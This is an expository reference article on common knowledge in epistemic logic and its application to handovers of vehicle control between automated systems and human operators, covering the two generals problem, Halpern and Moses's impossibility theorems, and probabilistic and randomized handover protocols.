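# Common knowledge in the handover of control between autonomous systems and human operators

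## What a handover of control is, and what common knowledge means

A handover is the passing of control of a vehicle, process or task from one party, the giver, to another, the receiver. Pilots hand control of an aircraft to each other, and air traffic controllers hand over flights. When a machine does some of the flying or driving, either the giver or the receiver may be a computer. A handover must also leave both parties knowing who has control, and each able to rely on the other knowing it. Logicians call the full form of this condition common knowledge, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have worked out what it requires since the late 1960s.

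A car is steering itself along a motorway while its driver reads. The lane markings run out at roadworks ahead, and the software cannot continue. The car sounds a chime and lights a symbol on the dashboard. This is a takeover request, a machine's signal that the operator must take control. If all goes well, the driver looks up, grips the wheel and starts steering, and the car stops steering itself.

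For that to happen safely, the driver has to know that the car has made the request, how long it will keep steering, and when it has stopped. The car's software needs evidence that the driver has noticed the request and is steering, not just resting their hands on the wheel. Each side also needs to know something about what the other knows. The car should not stop steering if the driver thinks there are ten seconds left, even if the driver is alert. And if the driver is waiting to feel the wheel come free while the software is waiting for a firmer pull before freeing it, the driver may wait too long.

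A control gap occurs when neither party is controlling, and a control overlap occurs when both are. In an overlap, for example, the driver might steer around a cone while the lane-keeping software steers back towards it. Not every gap or overlap is harmful. A one-second gap on a straight, empty road makes no difference, and a designer may want a short overlap to avoid a gap.

### Authority, control and belief

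"Who has control?" can be a question about authority, physical control or belief, and people often confuse the three. Rules or agreements, such as the captain's decision, the traffic code or the design of the system, determine who has authority, meaning who ought to be controlling the vehicle. Whoever's inputs are actually moving the vehicle has physical control. Each party also has a belief about who has control, so there are always at least two beliefs to track.

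Any one or two of the three can change without the rest. Suppose the rules put the driver in charge ten seconds after a takeover request, and the driver sleeps through it. The driver then has the authority, but nobody is steering, and the driver last believed that the car was. Or suppose a knee knocks the wheel and the steering software switches itself off. Physical control has passed to the driver although nobody decided to transfer anything, and a driver who missed the change now has a false belief about what the machine is doing, which is called mode confusion.

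Each party can believe either that it has control or that the other does. If each believes the other has control, a gap is likely, and if each believes it has control itself, an overlap is likely. The two can also agree and both be wrong. For example, the driver and the software may both believe that the car is steering itself when the steering motor has failed. A procedure that aligns the two beliefs therefore prevents a large class of errors, but not all of them.

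### Knowledge as what holds in every situation one cannot rule out

An exact account of "knowing that the other knows" requires a definition of knowledge that applies to both people and machines. The standard definition starts from possible situations. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) introduces it with the example of Amina, who walks into a room and finds a closed box with a coin lying flat inside. There are two possible situations, heads and tails, and she cannot tell which is the actual one. She knows that there is a coin, because there is one in both situations, but she does not know that it shows heads, because in one of them it shows tails. When she opens the box and sees heads, she can rule out the tails situation, so she then knows that the coin shows heads.

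Under the general definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies this definition to computers. Each processor has a history, which consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received, with clock times if it has a clock. The processor's view is the part of that history on which its knowledge is based, and it cannot distinguish two situations if its view is the same in both. Knowledge in this sense does not require awareness. "The car knows that the driver is holding the wheel" means that the driver is holding it in every course of events compatible with what the car has recorded.

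One consequence is that nobody can know something false. Another is that the car does not know the driver is holding the wheel, even when the driver is, if a weight hung on the wheel is a real possibility and would produce the same sensor reading as a pair of hands.

How much an agent knows also depends on what its view includes. Halpern and Moses often use a view that includes the agent's complete history, which amounts to perfect memory, because an action that is impossible with perfect memory is also impossible without it. A view that includes only the present state better describes a driver who heard the chime a minute ago and has forgotten it.

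The definition assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows (logical omniscience) and is fully aware of what she does not know. Baltag and colleagues concede that the second assumption is false of real people. The model is best read as an upper bound on what an operator knows. An operator who lacks some piece of knowledge in the model also lacks it in practice, but if she is tired or distracted, she may lack knowledge she has in the model.

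Modelling belief requires a small change, because an agent may have ruled out the situation she is actually in. In another story from Baltag and colleagues, somebody tells Amina's friend Bao, behind a closed door, that the coin shows heads. Bao then walks in, and Amina assumes he is as ignorant as she is. The situations she considers possible no longer include the actual one, because she is wrong about what Bao knows. Many handover errors have this form, with the driver mistaken about what the car has detected even though the car is behaving as designed.

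### From everyone knowing to common knowledge

Let $p$ be some fact and let the group consist of a machine $M$ and a human operator $H$. The definitions, which follow Halpern and Moses, build on one another:

- $K_M\,p$ says that $M$ knows $p$, and $K_H\,p$ that $H$ knows it.
- $E\,p$ says that everyone in the group knows $p$, here $K_M\,p \wedge K_H\,p$. This is mutual knowledge. It implies nothing about what either party knows of the other's knowledge.
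- $E^k p$ repeats "everyone knows that" $k$ times: $E^1 p = E\,p$, and $E^{k+1} p = E(E^k p)$.
- $C\,p$ says that $p$ is common knowledge, which means that $E^k p$ holds for every $k$, without end.

Nested knowledge is knowledge about another's knowledge to some stated finite depth, such as $K_H K_M\,p$ ("the operator knows that the machine knows $p$"). Common knowledge implies every finite level, and each level implies the ones below it. Unlike a car and its driver, some processors read everything they know from one shared memory. Halpern and Moses point out that the levels are equivalent for such processors, because whatever one knows, the others can read there too.

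The upper levels can make a practical difference, as shown by the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses take from Barwise. In a group of children, $k$ have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she herself is muddy. The children all reason perfectly and answer truthfully and simultaneously. The first $k-1$ times, everyone says no, and at the $k$th question all the muddy children say yes.

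Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each could see the other, so both knew that somebody was muddy before the father spoke. But Alice did not know that Bob knew, because she might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement she knows that he knows. When Bob answers no to the first question, she concludes that he must see mud on her, and he reasons the same way about her. If the father had said nothing, both would have kept answering no. In general, when $k$ children are muddy, they need $E^k$ of the fact that somebody is muddy, and they already have only $E^{k-1}$. It would not help if the father whispered the same sentence to each child without the others noticing.

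There is a second way to define common knowledge, which avoids the endless list. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge:

$$C\,p \;\leftrightarrow\; E(p \wedge C\,p)$$

Mathematicians call this a fixed-point definition, because $C\,p$ is a value of $X$ that solves $X = E(p \wedge X)$. The definition looks circular, and the equation has other solutions, such as a contradiction, which holds in no situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) resolves this by taking the greatest solution, the one that holds in the most situations. Barwise's *Three views of common knowledge* argues that the endless list and the fixed point are different notions and that the fixed point is the better analysis. However, the two coincide when knowledge is defined by indistinguishable situations.

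The fixed point is also easier to work with. It supports a finite test, because a fact that everyone knows whenever it holds is also common knowledge whenever it holds. It also shows how demanding common knowledge is. If either party knows that $p$ is common knowledge, then it is, and by the equation both parties know that it is, so neither can learn this before the other. Halpern and Moses conclude that when a fact becomes common knowledge, the histories of all the parties must change at the same moment. A message that takes time to travel changes the sender's history before the receiver's.

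David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), where he used it to explain how people coordinate, and Robert Aumann gave an influential mathematical definition in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an earlier mathematical treatment to Morris Friedell, in a 1967 technical report. Lewis was writing about what people have reason to believe, which need not be true, so he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate. The term "mutual knowledge" is more confusing. Some authors, including the philosopher Stephen Schiffer and the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, use it for the full, endless form, while in most logic and game theory it means only $E\,p$.

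### A light on the dashboard

The machinery is easiest to see at work on a very small handover problem. A machine $M$ turns on a warning light. The operator $H$ sees it. $M$ has no camera and cannot tell whether $H$ has looked. Let $p$ be "the light is on", and suppose the bulb never fails. Three situations are enough:

- *seen*: the light is on and $H$ has seen it. This is the actual situation.
- *missed*: the light is on and $H$ has not looked.
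- *off*: the light is off.

$M$ cannot tell *seen* from *missed*. $H$ can tell *seen* from the rest, but an operator who has not looked cannot tell *missed* from *off*. If one draws a line between any two situations that a party confuses, the result is a short chain:

*seen* —$M$— *missed* —$H$— *off*

A party knows something in a given situation if it is true in that situation and in every situation that the party's own lines lead to from there.

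| Statement | In symbols | Where it holds | True in *seen*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $p$ | *seen*, *missed* | yes |
| $M$ knows it is on | $K_M\,p$ | *seen*, *missed* | yes |
| $H$ knows it is on | $K_H\,p$ | *seen* | yes |
| Both know it is on | $E\,p$ | *seen* | yes |
| $H$ knows that $M$ knows | $K_H K_M\,p$ | *seen* | yes |
| $M$ knows that $H$ knows | $K_M K_H\,p$ | nowhere | no |
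| Both know that both know | $E^2 p$ | nowhere | no |
| It is common knowledge | $C\,p$ | nowhere | no |

So both sides know the light is on, but this is only mutual knowledge. It fails at the second level only because the machine does not know that the operator knows. On the chain, $E^k p$ holds if $p$ is true in every situation within $k$ steps, and common knowledge holds if $p$ is true in every situation the chain reaches. One step from *seen* reaches *missed*, where the light is still on, but two steps reach *off*, where it is not.

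The failure matters because a machine can act only on what it has recorded. $M$'s record is the same in *seen* and in *missed*, so it must do the same thing in both. If letting go of the controls would be dangerous in *missed*, a safe machine will not let go in *seen* either, even though the operator is ready to take over.

The obvious repair is a button that $H$ presses on seeing the light. Suppose that $H$ always does so, but that a press sometimes fails to register and $H$ cannot tell when. Two situations now replace *seen*. In *registered* the press has got through, and in *lost* it has not:

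*registered* —$H$— *lost* —$M$— *missed* —$H$— *off*

In *registered*, $M$ knows that $H$ knows, and $E^2 p$ holds. But $H$ cannot exclude *lost*, so $H$ does not know that $M$ knows that $H$ knows, and $E^3 p$ fails. A confirming beep from the machine that might go unheard adds one more link to the chain, which still ends at *off*. Common knowledge cannot arise this way over an unreliable channel, meaning one on which any message may fail to arrive without the sender being able to tell.

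The operator in the example knows more than a real one might. Any fact that holds in every situation of a model is common knowledge within the model, so $H$ knows that $M$ has no camera. A real driver may well think that the car is watching her eyes. She would then falsely believe that $M$ knows she has seen the light, and might expect it to release control at any moment.

### Where common knowledge comes from

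People nonetheless seem to have common knowledge of a great many things, and to get it quickly. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) examines how they do this. In its running example, Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Successive versions of the story add a corrected newspaper listing, a pen mark beside the correction and eventually a glimpse in a mirror. Each version gives Ann one more level of knowledge about Bob's knowledge, but Bob could still think of the wrong film. If Ann had to check every level before speaking, she would never speak, yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds.

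Perhaps people check the first three or four levels and assume the rest hold. Clark and Marshall accept that people may sometimes do this, but doubt that it is the normal method. They remark that a single drink can wipe out a person's ability to reason beyond four levels. They also cite a 1970 experiment in which fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could handle three levels, though much younger children use phrases like Ann's competently.

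Their own answer, adapted from Lewis, is that people look for a single state of affairs that supports all the levels at once. It must give both parties reason to believe that it holds, indicate to both that the other has reason to believe so too, and indicate to both the fact in question. Someone who has found such a basis doesn't need to work out any of the levels, because she could derive as many as she liked from it.

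One such basis is joint presence at an event, which Clark and Marshall call copresence. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. With evidence this good, Ann needs only weak assumptions to infer that the candle is common knowledge. She assumes that they are looking at the same time, that Bob is attending to what is in front of him, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she draws.

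The other is membership of a community. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers. This assumes that both parties belong to the community, that each knows the other does, and that everyone in it knows the fact. The counterpart for a machine is whatever its makers put into it before it enters service. A takeover symbol depends on this sort of common knowledge for its meaning, but a driver who has just collected an unfamiliar hire car may not belong to the community the designers had in mind.

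Clark and Marshall's full list has four entries, including two further kinds of copresence that need stronger assumptions: things the parties have talked about (linguistic copresence) and things associated with what is already present or mentioned. Speech, for instance, adds the assumption that the hearer has understood. A handover made by saying "You have control" relies on this assumption, and a read-back, in which the receiver repeats the words aloud, lets the speaker check it.

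In a handover, the two sources do different jobs. Knowledge of what the symbols and phrases mean can come from training and will last for years, but training cannot establish who is steering at this moment. Clark and Brennan (1991) observe in *Grounding in communication* that people who act together have to update what they hold in common moment by moment. A change of control is such an update, so it calls for something like copresence every time it happens.

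Joint presence is hard to arrange with a machine, and Halpern and Moses note that there is no obvious way to imitate it by passing messages. In the dashboard example, the light is in front of the operator and under the machine's control, a little like the candle on the table, but the machine has no evidence of the operator's attention. A camera could supply it. If the camera always detected correctly whether $H$ had seen the light, $M$ would no longer confuse *seen* with *missed*, the first link of the chain would vanish, and the light would be common knowledge as soon as $H$ saw it. $H$ must also know that the camera is there and that it never errs. If the camera can mistake a vacant stare for a look, *missed* is back on the chain. If $H$ is merely unsure whether the car has a camera, the chain runs through the situation in which it has none, and from there to *off*.

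## Proofs that an unreliable channel cannot create common knowledge

In the dashboard example, each extra confirmation made the chain of situations longer, but the chain still ended at *off*. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no other exchange of signals over an unreliable channel can do better. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published a proof in 1975, in a paper on computer networks that used gangsters to illustrate the problem. The database researcher Jim Gray replaced the gangsters with generals in 1978, and the problem is now known as "coordinated attack" or "two generals". According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

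### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops overlooking a valley held by the enemy. If both divisions attack at once they will win, but if only one attacks it will lose. They have made no plans. General A wants to attack the next day, but neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this night, every trip succeeds. How long will it take the generals to arrange the attack?

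A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it an hour later. A does not know that B has the message, and B would stay in camp without it, so A will not attack until he hears back. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B knows that A is waiting for it but not whether A has received it, so B will not attack until A acknowledges the acknowledgement. Each message that arrives adds one level of nested knowledge, but its sender does not know that it arrived.

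This suggests that they will never finish but doesn't prove it, because the generals could try another scheme, such as sending ten messengers at once or agreeing to attack after the fourth acknowledgement. A proof has to cover every scheme, and the usual proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack.

The proof assumes that each general follows fixed rules, so the messages he has received and the time on his clock determine what he does. It also assumes that the rules are correct, meaning that neither general ever attacks unless the other attacks at the same moment. Finally, it assumes that nobody attacks if no message arrives, since there was no plan to begin with. The claim is that, for any $d$, the generals do not attack after $d$ messages have arrived.

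- For $d = 0$ this is one of the assumptions.
- Suppose the claim holds for $d = k$, and suppose that the generals nevertheless attack in some course of events in which $k+1$ messages have arrived. Take the last message to arrive, and say that it went from A to B. Now imagine that this message had gone astray, along with everything anyone sent later. A would have received exactly the same messages as before, so he would still attack. His rules never let him attack alone, so B would attack too. But in this version of events only $k$ messages have arrived, and the generals do not attack after $k$ messages. This is a contradiction, so the claim holds for $k+1$ as well.

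The sender of the last message in any scheme has to act without knowing whether it arrived. The receiver therefore has to act whether or not it arrives, so the scheme would work equally well without it. The message before it then becomes the last one and can be removed for the same reason.

### Attacking together requires common knowledge of the attack

Yemini and Cohen gave a detailed proof of this kind in 1979, and remarked that such backward arguments would be shorter and more convincing with proper formal tools. *Common knowledge revisited* credits the impossibility result to them and a proof in terms of knowledge to Halpern and Moses. The knowledge-based proof has two parts. The first shows that the generals cannot attack together without common knowledge of the attack. The second shows that unreliable messages cannot produce common knowledge, and it also applies to a car and a driver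 because it does not depend on the generals' situation.

The first part is Proposition 4 in Halpern and Moses. Let $a$ be the fact that both generals are attacking, and suppose that $a$ holds. Consider any situation that A cannot distinguish from the actual one. A's history is the same there, and his rules are deterministic, so he attacks there too. Because the rules are correct, B also attacks there. So $a$ holds in every situation that A cannot rule out, which means that A knows $a$. The same argument shows that B knows $a$. In symbols,

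$$a \rightarrow E\,a$$

holds in every situation. This meets the finite test for common knowledge, and therefore

$$a \rightarrow C\,a.$$

The second formula follows from the first because both generals can apply the first themselves. If $a$ holds, both know $a$. Both also know that $a$ implies $E\,a$, so both know $E\,a$, which is $E^2 a$. Repeating this step gives $E^k a$ for every $k$.

The argument depends on the attacks being simultaneous. If B were free to attack an hour after A, A could not infer from his own attack that B was attacking at that moment.

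Halpern and Moses use the result to show that, contrary to a common suggestion, some joint actions require more than any finite depth of knowledge. A finite depth is enough for the muddy children. The generals can also reach $E^k$ of many facts for any $k$, provided that the first $k$ messages arrive, but no finite $k$ is enough for a simultaneous attack.

### What counts as an unreliable channel

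The second part needs a definition of unreliability. Halpern and Moses find a complete definition cumbersome, so they state two conditions that any reasonable definition must meet. They call communication "not guaranteed" when both conditions hold.

- *NG1*: Whatever has happened so far, it is possible that no message will arrive from now on.
- *NG2*: If a party receives nothing during some period, then for all that party can tell, nobody else received anything during that period either.

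In both conditions, the alternative course of events has the same starting states and clock readings as the actual one and differs only in what happens to the messages.

The proof relies mainly on NG2. If a remote operator sends a vehicle five commands in ten seconds and hears nothing back, then under NG2 the operator cannot rule out that all five were lost. A channel that always warned the sender of a loss would violate NG2, because a sender who got no warning would know that the message had arrived. NG2 also fails for two people in the same room who can see each other's faces, at least if they never misread what they see.

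### Messages make no difference to common knowledge

Theorem 5 compares two courses of events. In $r$, some messages have arrived by time $t$. In $r^-$, the parties start in the same states and their clocks show the same readings, but nothing has arrived by $t$. If communication is not guaranteed, then for every fact $\varphi$ and every group of at least two parties,

$$C\varphi \text{ holds in } r \text{ at } t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C\varphi \text{ holds in } r^- \text{ at } t.$$

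So nothing is common knowledge after an exchange of messages unless it would also have been common knowledge had they all failed to arrive.

The proof uses the lemma that if even one party has the same history in two situations, a fact is common knowledge in both or in neither. This is because a party always knows when something is common knowledge in its group, and what it knows depends only on its history.

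The rest of the proof repeats the generals' induction, now on the number of messages that have arrived by $t$. If none has arrived in $r$, then any party has the same history in $r$ and $r^-$, and the lemma gives the result. If $k+1$ messages have arrived, let $i$ be a party other than the receiver of the last one. Since $i$ has received nothing after that message arrived, by NG2 there is a course of events $r'$ in which $i$ has the same history but neither the last message nor any later one arrives. By the lemma, $\varphi$ is common knowledge in $r$ at $t$ exactly if it is in $r'$. At most $k$ messages have arrived in $r'$, so by the induction hypothesis $\varphi$ is common knowledge in $r'$ at $t$ exactly if it is in $r^-$. The same equivalence therefore holds between $r$ and $r^-$.

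The theorem allows some facts to become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can read one global clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Because the equivalence runs in both directions, messages can't undo common knowledge either. Anything that would be common knowledge at five o'clock if no messages had arrived is common knowledge at five o'clock whatever messages have arrived.

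Corollary 6 combines Proposition 4 and Theorem 5 for the generals. If no messages are delivered, the generals do not attack, so it cannot be common knowledge that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, delivering messages cannot make it common knowledge either. By Proposition 4, the generals therefore never attack under any correct protocol for the coordinated attack problem.

One might blame all this on the messages that vanish, and expect the problem to go away on a channel that always delivers in the end. It does not, if there is no limit to how long a delivery may take. Theorem 7 replaces NG1 with a weaker condition, that however long a period one names, it is possible for no message to arrive during it. The conclusion is the same as before, and so is the proof, because the proof of Theorem 5 used only NG2. A mobile data link that keeps resending until it succeeds is therefore no better for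 this purpose than one that gives up. At the moment when the parties must act, a message that is still on its way has had the same effect as a lost one. (A firm limit on the delay does not fully solve the problem either, if the exact delay is uncertain, but then weaker forms of shared knowledge come within reach.)

### The same result for a handover of control

Halpern and Moses do not discuss handovers of control, and the derivation that follows is this reference's own.

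Let the machine $M$ be the giver and the operator $H$ the receiver. Suppose the designer requires exactly one of them to be controlling at every instant, with no control gap or control overlap. Suppose also that each party's own state determines whether it is controlling. The software is either sending steering commands or not, the operator is either steering or not, and each can tell which. Let $q$ be the fact that control has passed, meaning that $H$ is controlling and $M$ is not.

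1. Suppose $q$ holds. In every situation that $H$ cannot rule out, $H$ is controlling, because $H$'s own state shows it. Exactly one party controls, so in all of those situations $M$ is not controlling. Hence $H$ knows $q$.
2. In every situation that $M$ cannot rule out, $M$ is not controlling. Exactly one party controls, so in all of those situations it must be $H$. Hence $M$ knows $q$.
3. So $q \rightarrow E\,q$ holds in every situation, and therefore $q \rightarrow C\,q$. Whenever control has passed, it is common knowledge that it has passed.
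4. If the channel between them is unreliable, Theorem 5 applies. If $q$ is common knowledge at time $t$, it would also have been common knowledge at $t$ had no message arrived. Common knowledge is always true, so control would have passed by $t$ in silence as well.

The same argument, with the roles exchanged, applies to the fact that $M$ is still controlling. Who has control at a given moment therefore depends only on the parties' initial states and clock readings. A takeover request that might go unheard cannot change who has control, even if the parties add a read-back or a confirmation of the read-back.

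The theorem can apply even to a driver sitting inside the car, because a message in this model is anything by which one party learns about the other, including a chime or the pull of a hand on the steering wheel. If either may go unnoticed, as the light and the button press could in the dashboard example, the channel between car and driver is unreliable.

The requirement of exactly one controller at every instant is much stricter than most real handovers need. Some designs still meet it by avoiding one of the steps above.

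One way is to fix the time of the transfer beforehand. Suppose that when a remotely supervised vehicle sets off, its software and its operator already have common knowledge that control will pass at 14:00, and suppose their clocks always agree. At 14:00 both act, and it is common knowledge that control has passed. This is consistent with Theorem 5, because the same thing would have happened without any messages.

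But the transfer then has to happen at 14:00 in every case. If the operator falls ill at 13:50 and sends a message to cancel it, the parties cannot act on the message without giving up the guarantee. They also cannot use the channel to agree on the time, because a message at 13:30 proposing 14:00 raises the generals' problem again. And if the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, neither party or both will be in control for that long. Lost-link plans, which settle in advance what a remotely piloted aircraft will do if its radio link fails, use part of this idea.

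The other way is to have a single switch that fixes authority for both parties, such as a selector in the steering system that connects the wheels either to the software or to the operator's controls. The selector cannot be in both positions, so exactly one party has authority at every instant, even if nobody knows which. The derivation fails here because a party's own state no longer determines whether it is in control. For example, the operator may be turning a steering wheel that the selector has disconnected.

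If both parties can always read the selector without delay or error, it works like the shared memory in which all levels of knowledge are equivalent, and its position is common knowledge. But an operator at the far end of a radio link can send a command to move the selector and not know for some time whether it has moved, so its position is not common knowledge. Mode confusion is therefore possible, although exactly one party still has authority at any time. The selector also does not prevent a control gap if the operator who receives authority is asleep.

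### Accepting a small chance of failure

Theorem 5 rules out certainty but not high reliability. Halpern and Moses note that, under suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, a protocol can ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too. They leave the details to the reader, but these are short for a handover.

The giver sends an offer of control. The receiver takes control on getting the offer, and sends an acknowledgement. The giver lets go only on getting the acknowledgement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each message fails to arrive with probability 0.1, independently of the others. There are three possible outcomes:

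- The offer does not arrive. The giver keeps control and there is no transfer. The probability is 0.10.
- The offer arrives but the acknowledgement does not. The receiver has taken control and the giver has not let go, so there is a lasting control overlap. The probability is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.
- Both messages arrive, and the transfer is clean, apart from a short overlap while the acknowledgement is on its way. The probability is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

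This protocol never produces a control gap, because the giver keeps control until the receiver has taken over. Repeating the acknowledgement is an easy way to make a lasting overlap rarer. If the receiver sends three copies and the losses are independent, all three are lost with probability 0.001, and the probability of a lasting overlap falls to $0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$.

If the giver lets go as soon as it sends the offer, the giver and receiver are never both in control, but nobody is in control if the offer does not arrive, which happens with probability 0.10.

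| When the giver lets go | Acknowledgements sent | No transfer | Lasting gap | Lasting overlap | Clean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On getting the acknowledgement | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| On getting the acknowledgement | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.8991 |
| On sending the offer | none | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The rule for letting go thus determines which kind of failure can occur, and the number of copies determines how often it does. The better rule depends on the task. In a car on a bend, it is probably worse for nobody to steer than for two parties to steer for a while. If a nurse and a computer can both order doses from the same drug pump, an overlap might double the dose, while a short gap might do no harm.

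The extra copies also improve what the parties know. With a single acknowledgement, a giver who sends an offer hears nothing with probability $0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19$. Given that silence, the chance that the offer failed and the giver is still alone in control is $0.10/0.19$, or about 53 percent. In the other 47 percent of cases, the receiver is in control as well. With three acknowledgements, silence means that the offer failed in about 99 percent of cases, so the giver can keep control with some confidence and try again.

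After taking control, the receiver gets no further message and can only estimate the probability that the giver has let go. That probability is 90 percent if the receiver sends one acknowledgement and 99.9 percent if the receiver sends three, but it never reaches 100 percent, however many copies are sent.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that losses are independent, which is often wrong. If a vehicle enters a tunnel just after the offer arrives, all three acknowledgements will probably fail together. In the extreme case, where the copies are always either all lost or all delivered, the probability of an overlap goes back up to 0.09. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that in the situations the generals' story represents, the probability of a loss is often hard to determine. An engineer who calculates 0.0009 should therefore check how the losses are distributed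 in time as well as how many there are.

A giver who repeats the offer until an acknowledgement arrives will also usually end an overlap quickly, but this is not guaranteed. Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol over such a channel can ensure even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, unless neither ever attacks.

### When an adversary chooses which messages fail

The calculation so far assumes that messages are lost by chance. An adversary jamming the link can let the offer through and block every acknowledgement, which causes an overlap every time, however many copies are sent.

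The parties can defend themselves by tossing coins. Varghese and Lynch published a randomized protocol for the generals in 1996, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse it in terms of knowledge. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, $R$, and in each round each party sends the other everything it knows. The adversary decides which messages get through, but cannot see the coin tosses or read the messages. In a handover between two parties who are both willing, it would work as follows:

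1. Before the first message, one party secretly draws a number $k$ between 1 and $R$, with equal chances, and includes it in everything it sends.
2. Each party keeps track of its level. It starts at 0, rises to 1 when the party has heard from the other, and after that is always one more than the highest level that the party knows the other to have reached.
3. After round $R$, a party carries out its side of the transfer if it knows $k$ and its level is at least $k$. Otherwise it does nothing.

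The two parties' levels never end up more than one apart, so the parties disagree only if $k$ equals the higher of two unequal levels. The adversary can make the levels unequal but does not know $k$, so the chance of a disagreement is at most $1/R$. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels are levels of nested knowledge. A party at level $n$ knows $E^{n-1}$ of the fact that both were willing, but not $E^n$. The protocol in effect picks a depth of knowledge at random and checks whether each party has reached it. If only the receiver has, there is an overlap, and if only the giver has, there is a gap.

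They also prove that no protocol can do better if it must always complete the transfer when every message arrives. For any such protocol, some pattern of losses makes the parties disagree with probability at least $1/R$. Varghese and Lynch had shown a slightly weaker bound, $1/(R+1)$.

The proof adds probabilities to the generals' induction. It starts from the case in which every message arrives and both parties are certain to act, then removes messages from the end until none are left and neither party is allowed to act. At each removal, one party notices no change, so its probability of acting stays the same. The other party's probability can differ from it by at most $\epsilon$, the permitted chance of disagreement. The probability must fall from 1 to 0 in $R$ steps of at most $\epsilon$ each, so $\epsilon$ is at least $1/R$.

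The chance of disagreement falls slowly with more rounds. Ten rounds leave a 10 percent chance, and reducing it to 0.1 percent takes a thousand. When losses were random and independent, one offer and three acknowledgements already brought it slightly below 0.1 percent. The limit is less severe if the adversary is weaker. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum consider a channel that delivers at least one message in every round. The lower bound then shrinks by a factor of three with each round, but never reaches zero.

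## Weaker kinds of shared knowledge that can be reached

Even if the channel between giver and receiver never loses a message and delivers every message within a fixed time, a small uncertainty about how long each message takes prevents common knowledge. All real equipment has some uncertainty of this kind, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody ever gains common knowledge of anything new. People and machines still coordinate, so they must be relying on a weaker kind of shared knowledge.

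### Each level of knowledge costs a delay

In Halpern and Moses's example, two processors called R2 and D2 share a link. Every message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly $\epsilon$ seconds, and this is common knowledge. R2 sends D2 a message that D2 was not expecting and that does not say when it was sent. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one second, and the message is sent at second 0 and arrives at second 1.

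- R2 cannot be sure that D2 has the message until second 1. From then on, R2 knows that D2 knows.
- When the message arrives, D2 cannot tell whether R2 sent it just then or a second earlier. If R2 sent it just then, R2 needs another second to be sure of its arrival. D2 therefore has to wait a second after receiving the message before it knows that R2 knows that D2 knows.
- For all R2 can tell, D2 received the message at second 1 and is waiting until second 2. So R2 has to wait until second 2 before it knows that D2 has finished waiting.

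For each $k$, $(K_R K_D)^k$ of the fact that R2 has sent the message begins to hold $k\epsilon$ seconds after R2 sends it. Common knowledge requires this to hold for every $k$ at once, so it never holds.

The reason is again a chain of situations. Write 0→1 for "sent at second 0, arrives at second 1". At second 2 the chain is:

*0→1* —D2— *1→1* —R2— *1→2* —D2— *2→2* —R2— *2→3* —D2— *3→3*

In the last situation, R2 has not yet sent anything. Waiting another second adds two links to the chain, but the chain still ends in a situation where R2 has not sent the message.

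*Common knowledge revisited* uses the same example of Alice and Bob and points out that they fail to reach common knowledge however small $\epsilon$ is, even if the message always arrives within a nanosecond. But if every message took exactly one second, its sending would become common knowledge one second after it was sent. Its sending would also become common knowledge if both parties read a single clock and the message stated when it was sent. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, so even a long delay does no harm if both parties know exactly how long it is.

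### Even a handshake is not enough

Theorem 8 in Halpern and Moses extends this to any system with "temporal imprecision", which roughly means that everything one party did and observed could have happened very slightly later without changing what the other party observed. They argue that all practical systems have this property, because there is always some doubt about when each party started up and how long each message took. By the theorem, a fact in such a system is common knowledge at time $t$ if and only if it was common knowledge at time 0.

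Suppose that a driver's whole history could have run a hundredth of a second late without the car noticing. At noon, the car cannot tell this delayed version of events from the actual one. In the delayed version, the driver's history at noon is exactly the history she actually had a hundredth of a second before noon, so she cannot tell those two situations apart. As in the proof of Theorem 5, two situations have the same common knowledge if even one party cannot tell them apart. So whatever is common knowledge at noon was common knowledge a hundredth of a second earlier, and the same step can be repeated back to the start.

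Theorem 5 allows for facts that become common knowledge when a shared clock reaches a certain time. Theorem 8 rules this out for systems with temporal imprecision, because they have no clock that both parties read at exactly the same instant. The perfect camera in the dashboard example also fails to create common knowledge if it takes somewhere between 20 and 40 milliseconds to register a glance.

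The argument also applies to people. The muddy children do not all take in their father's words at the same instant, so they never have common knowledge of what he said. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, add that two people who look each other in the eye while shaking hands on a deal do not gain common knowledge of it, because the time nerves take to carry a signal is also slightly uncertain. Economists have discussed the difficulty since the 1980s, and some call it the Halpern–Moses paradox.

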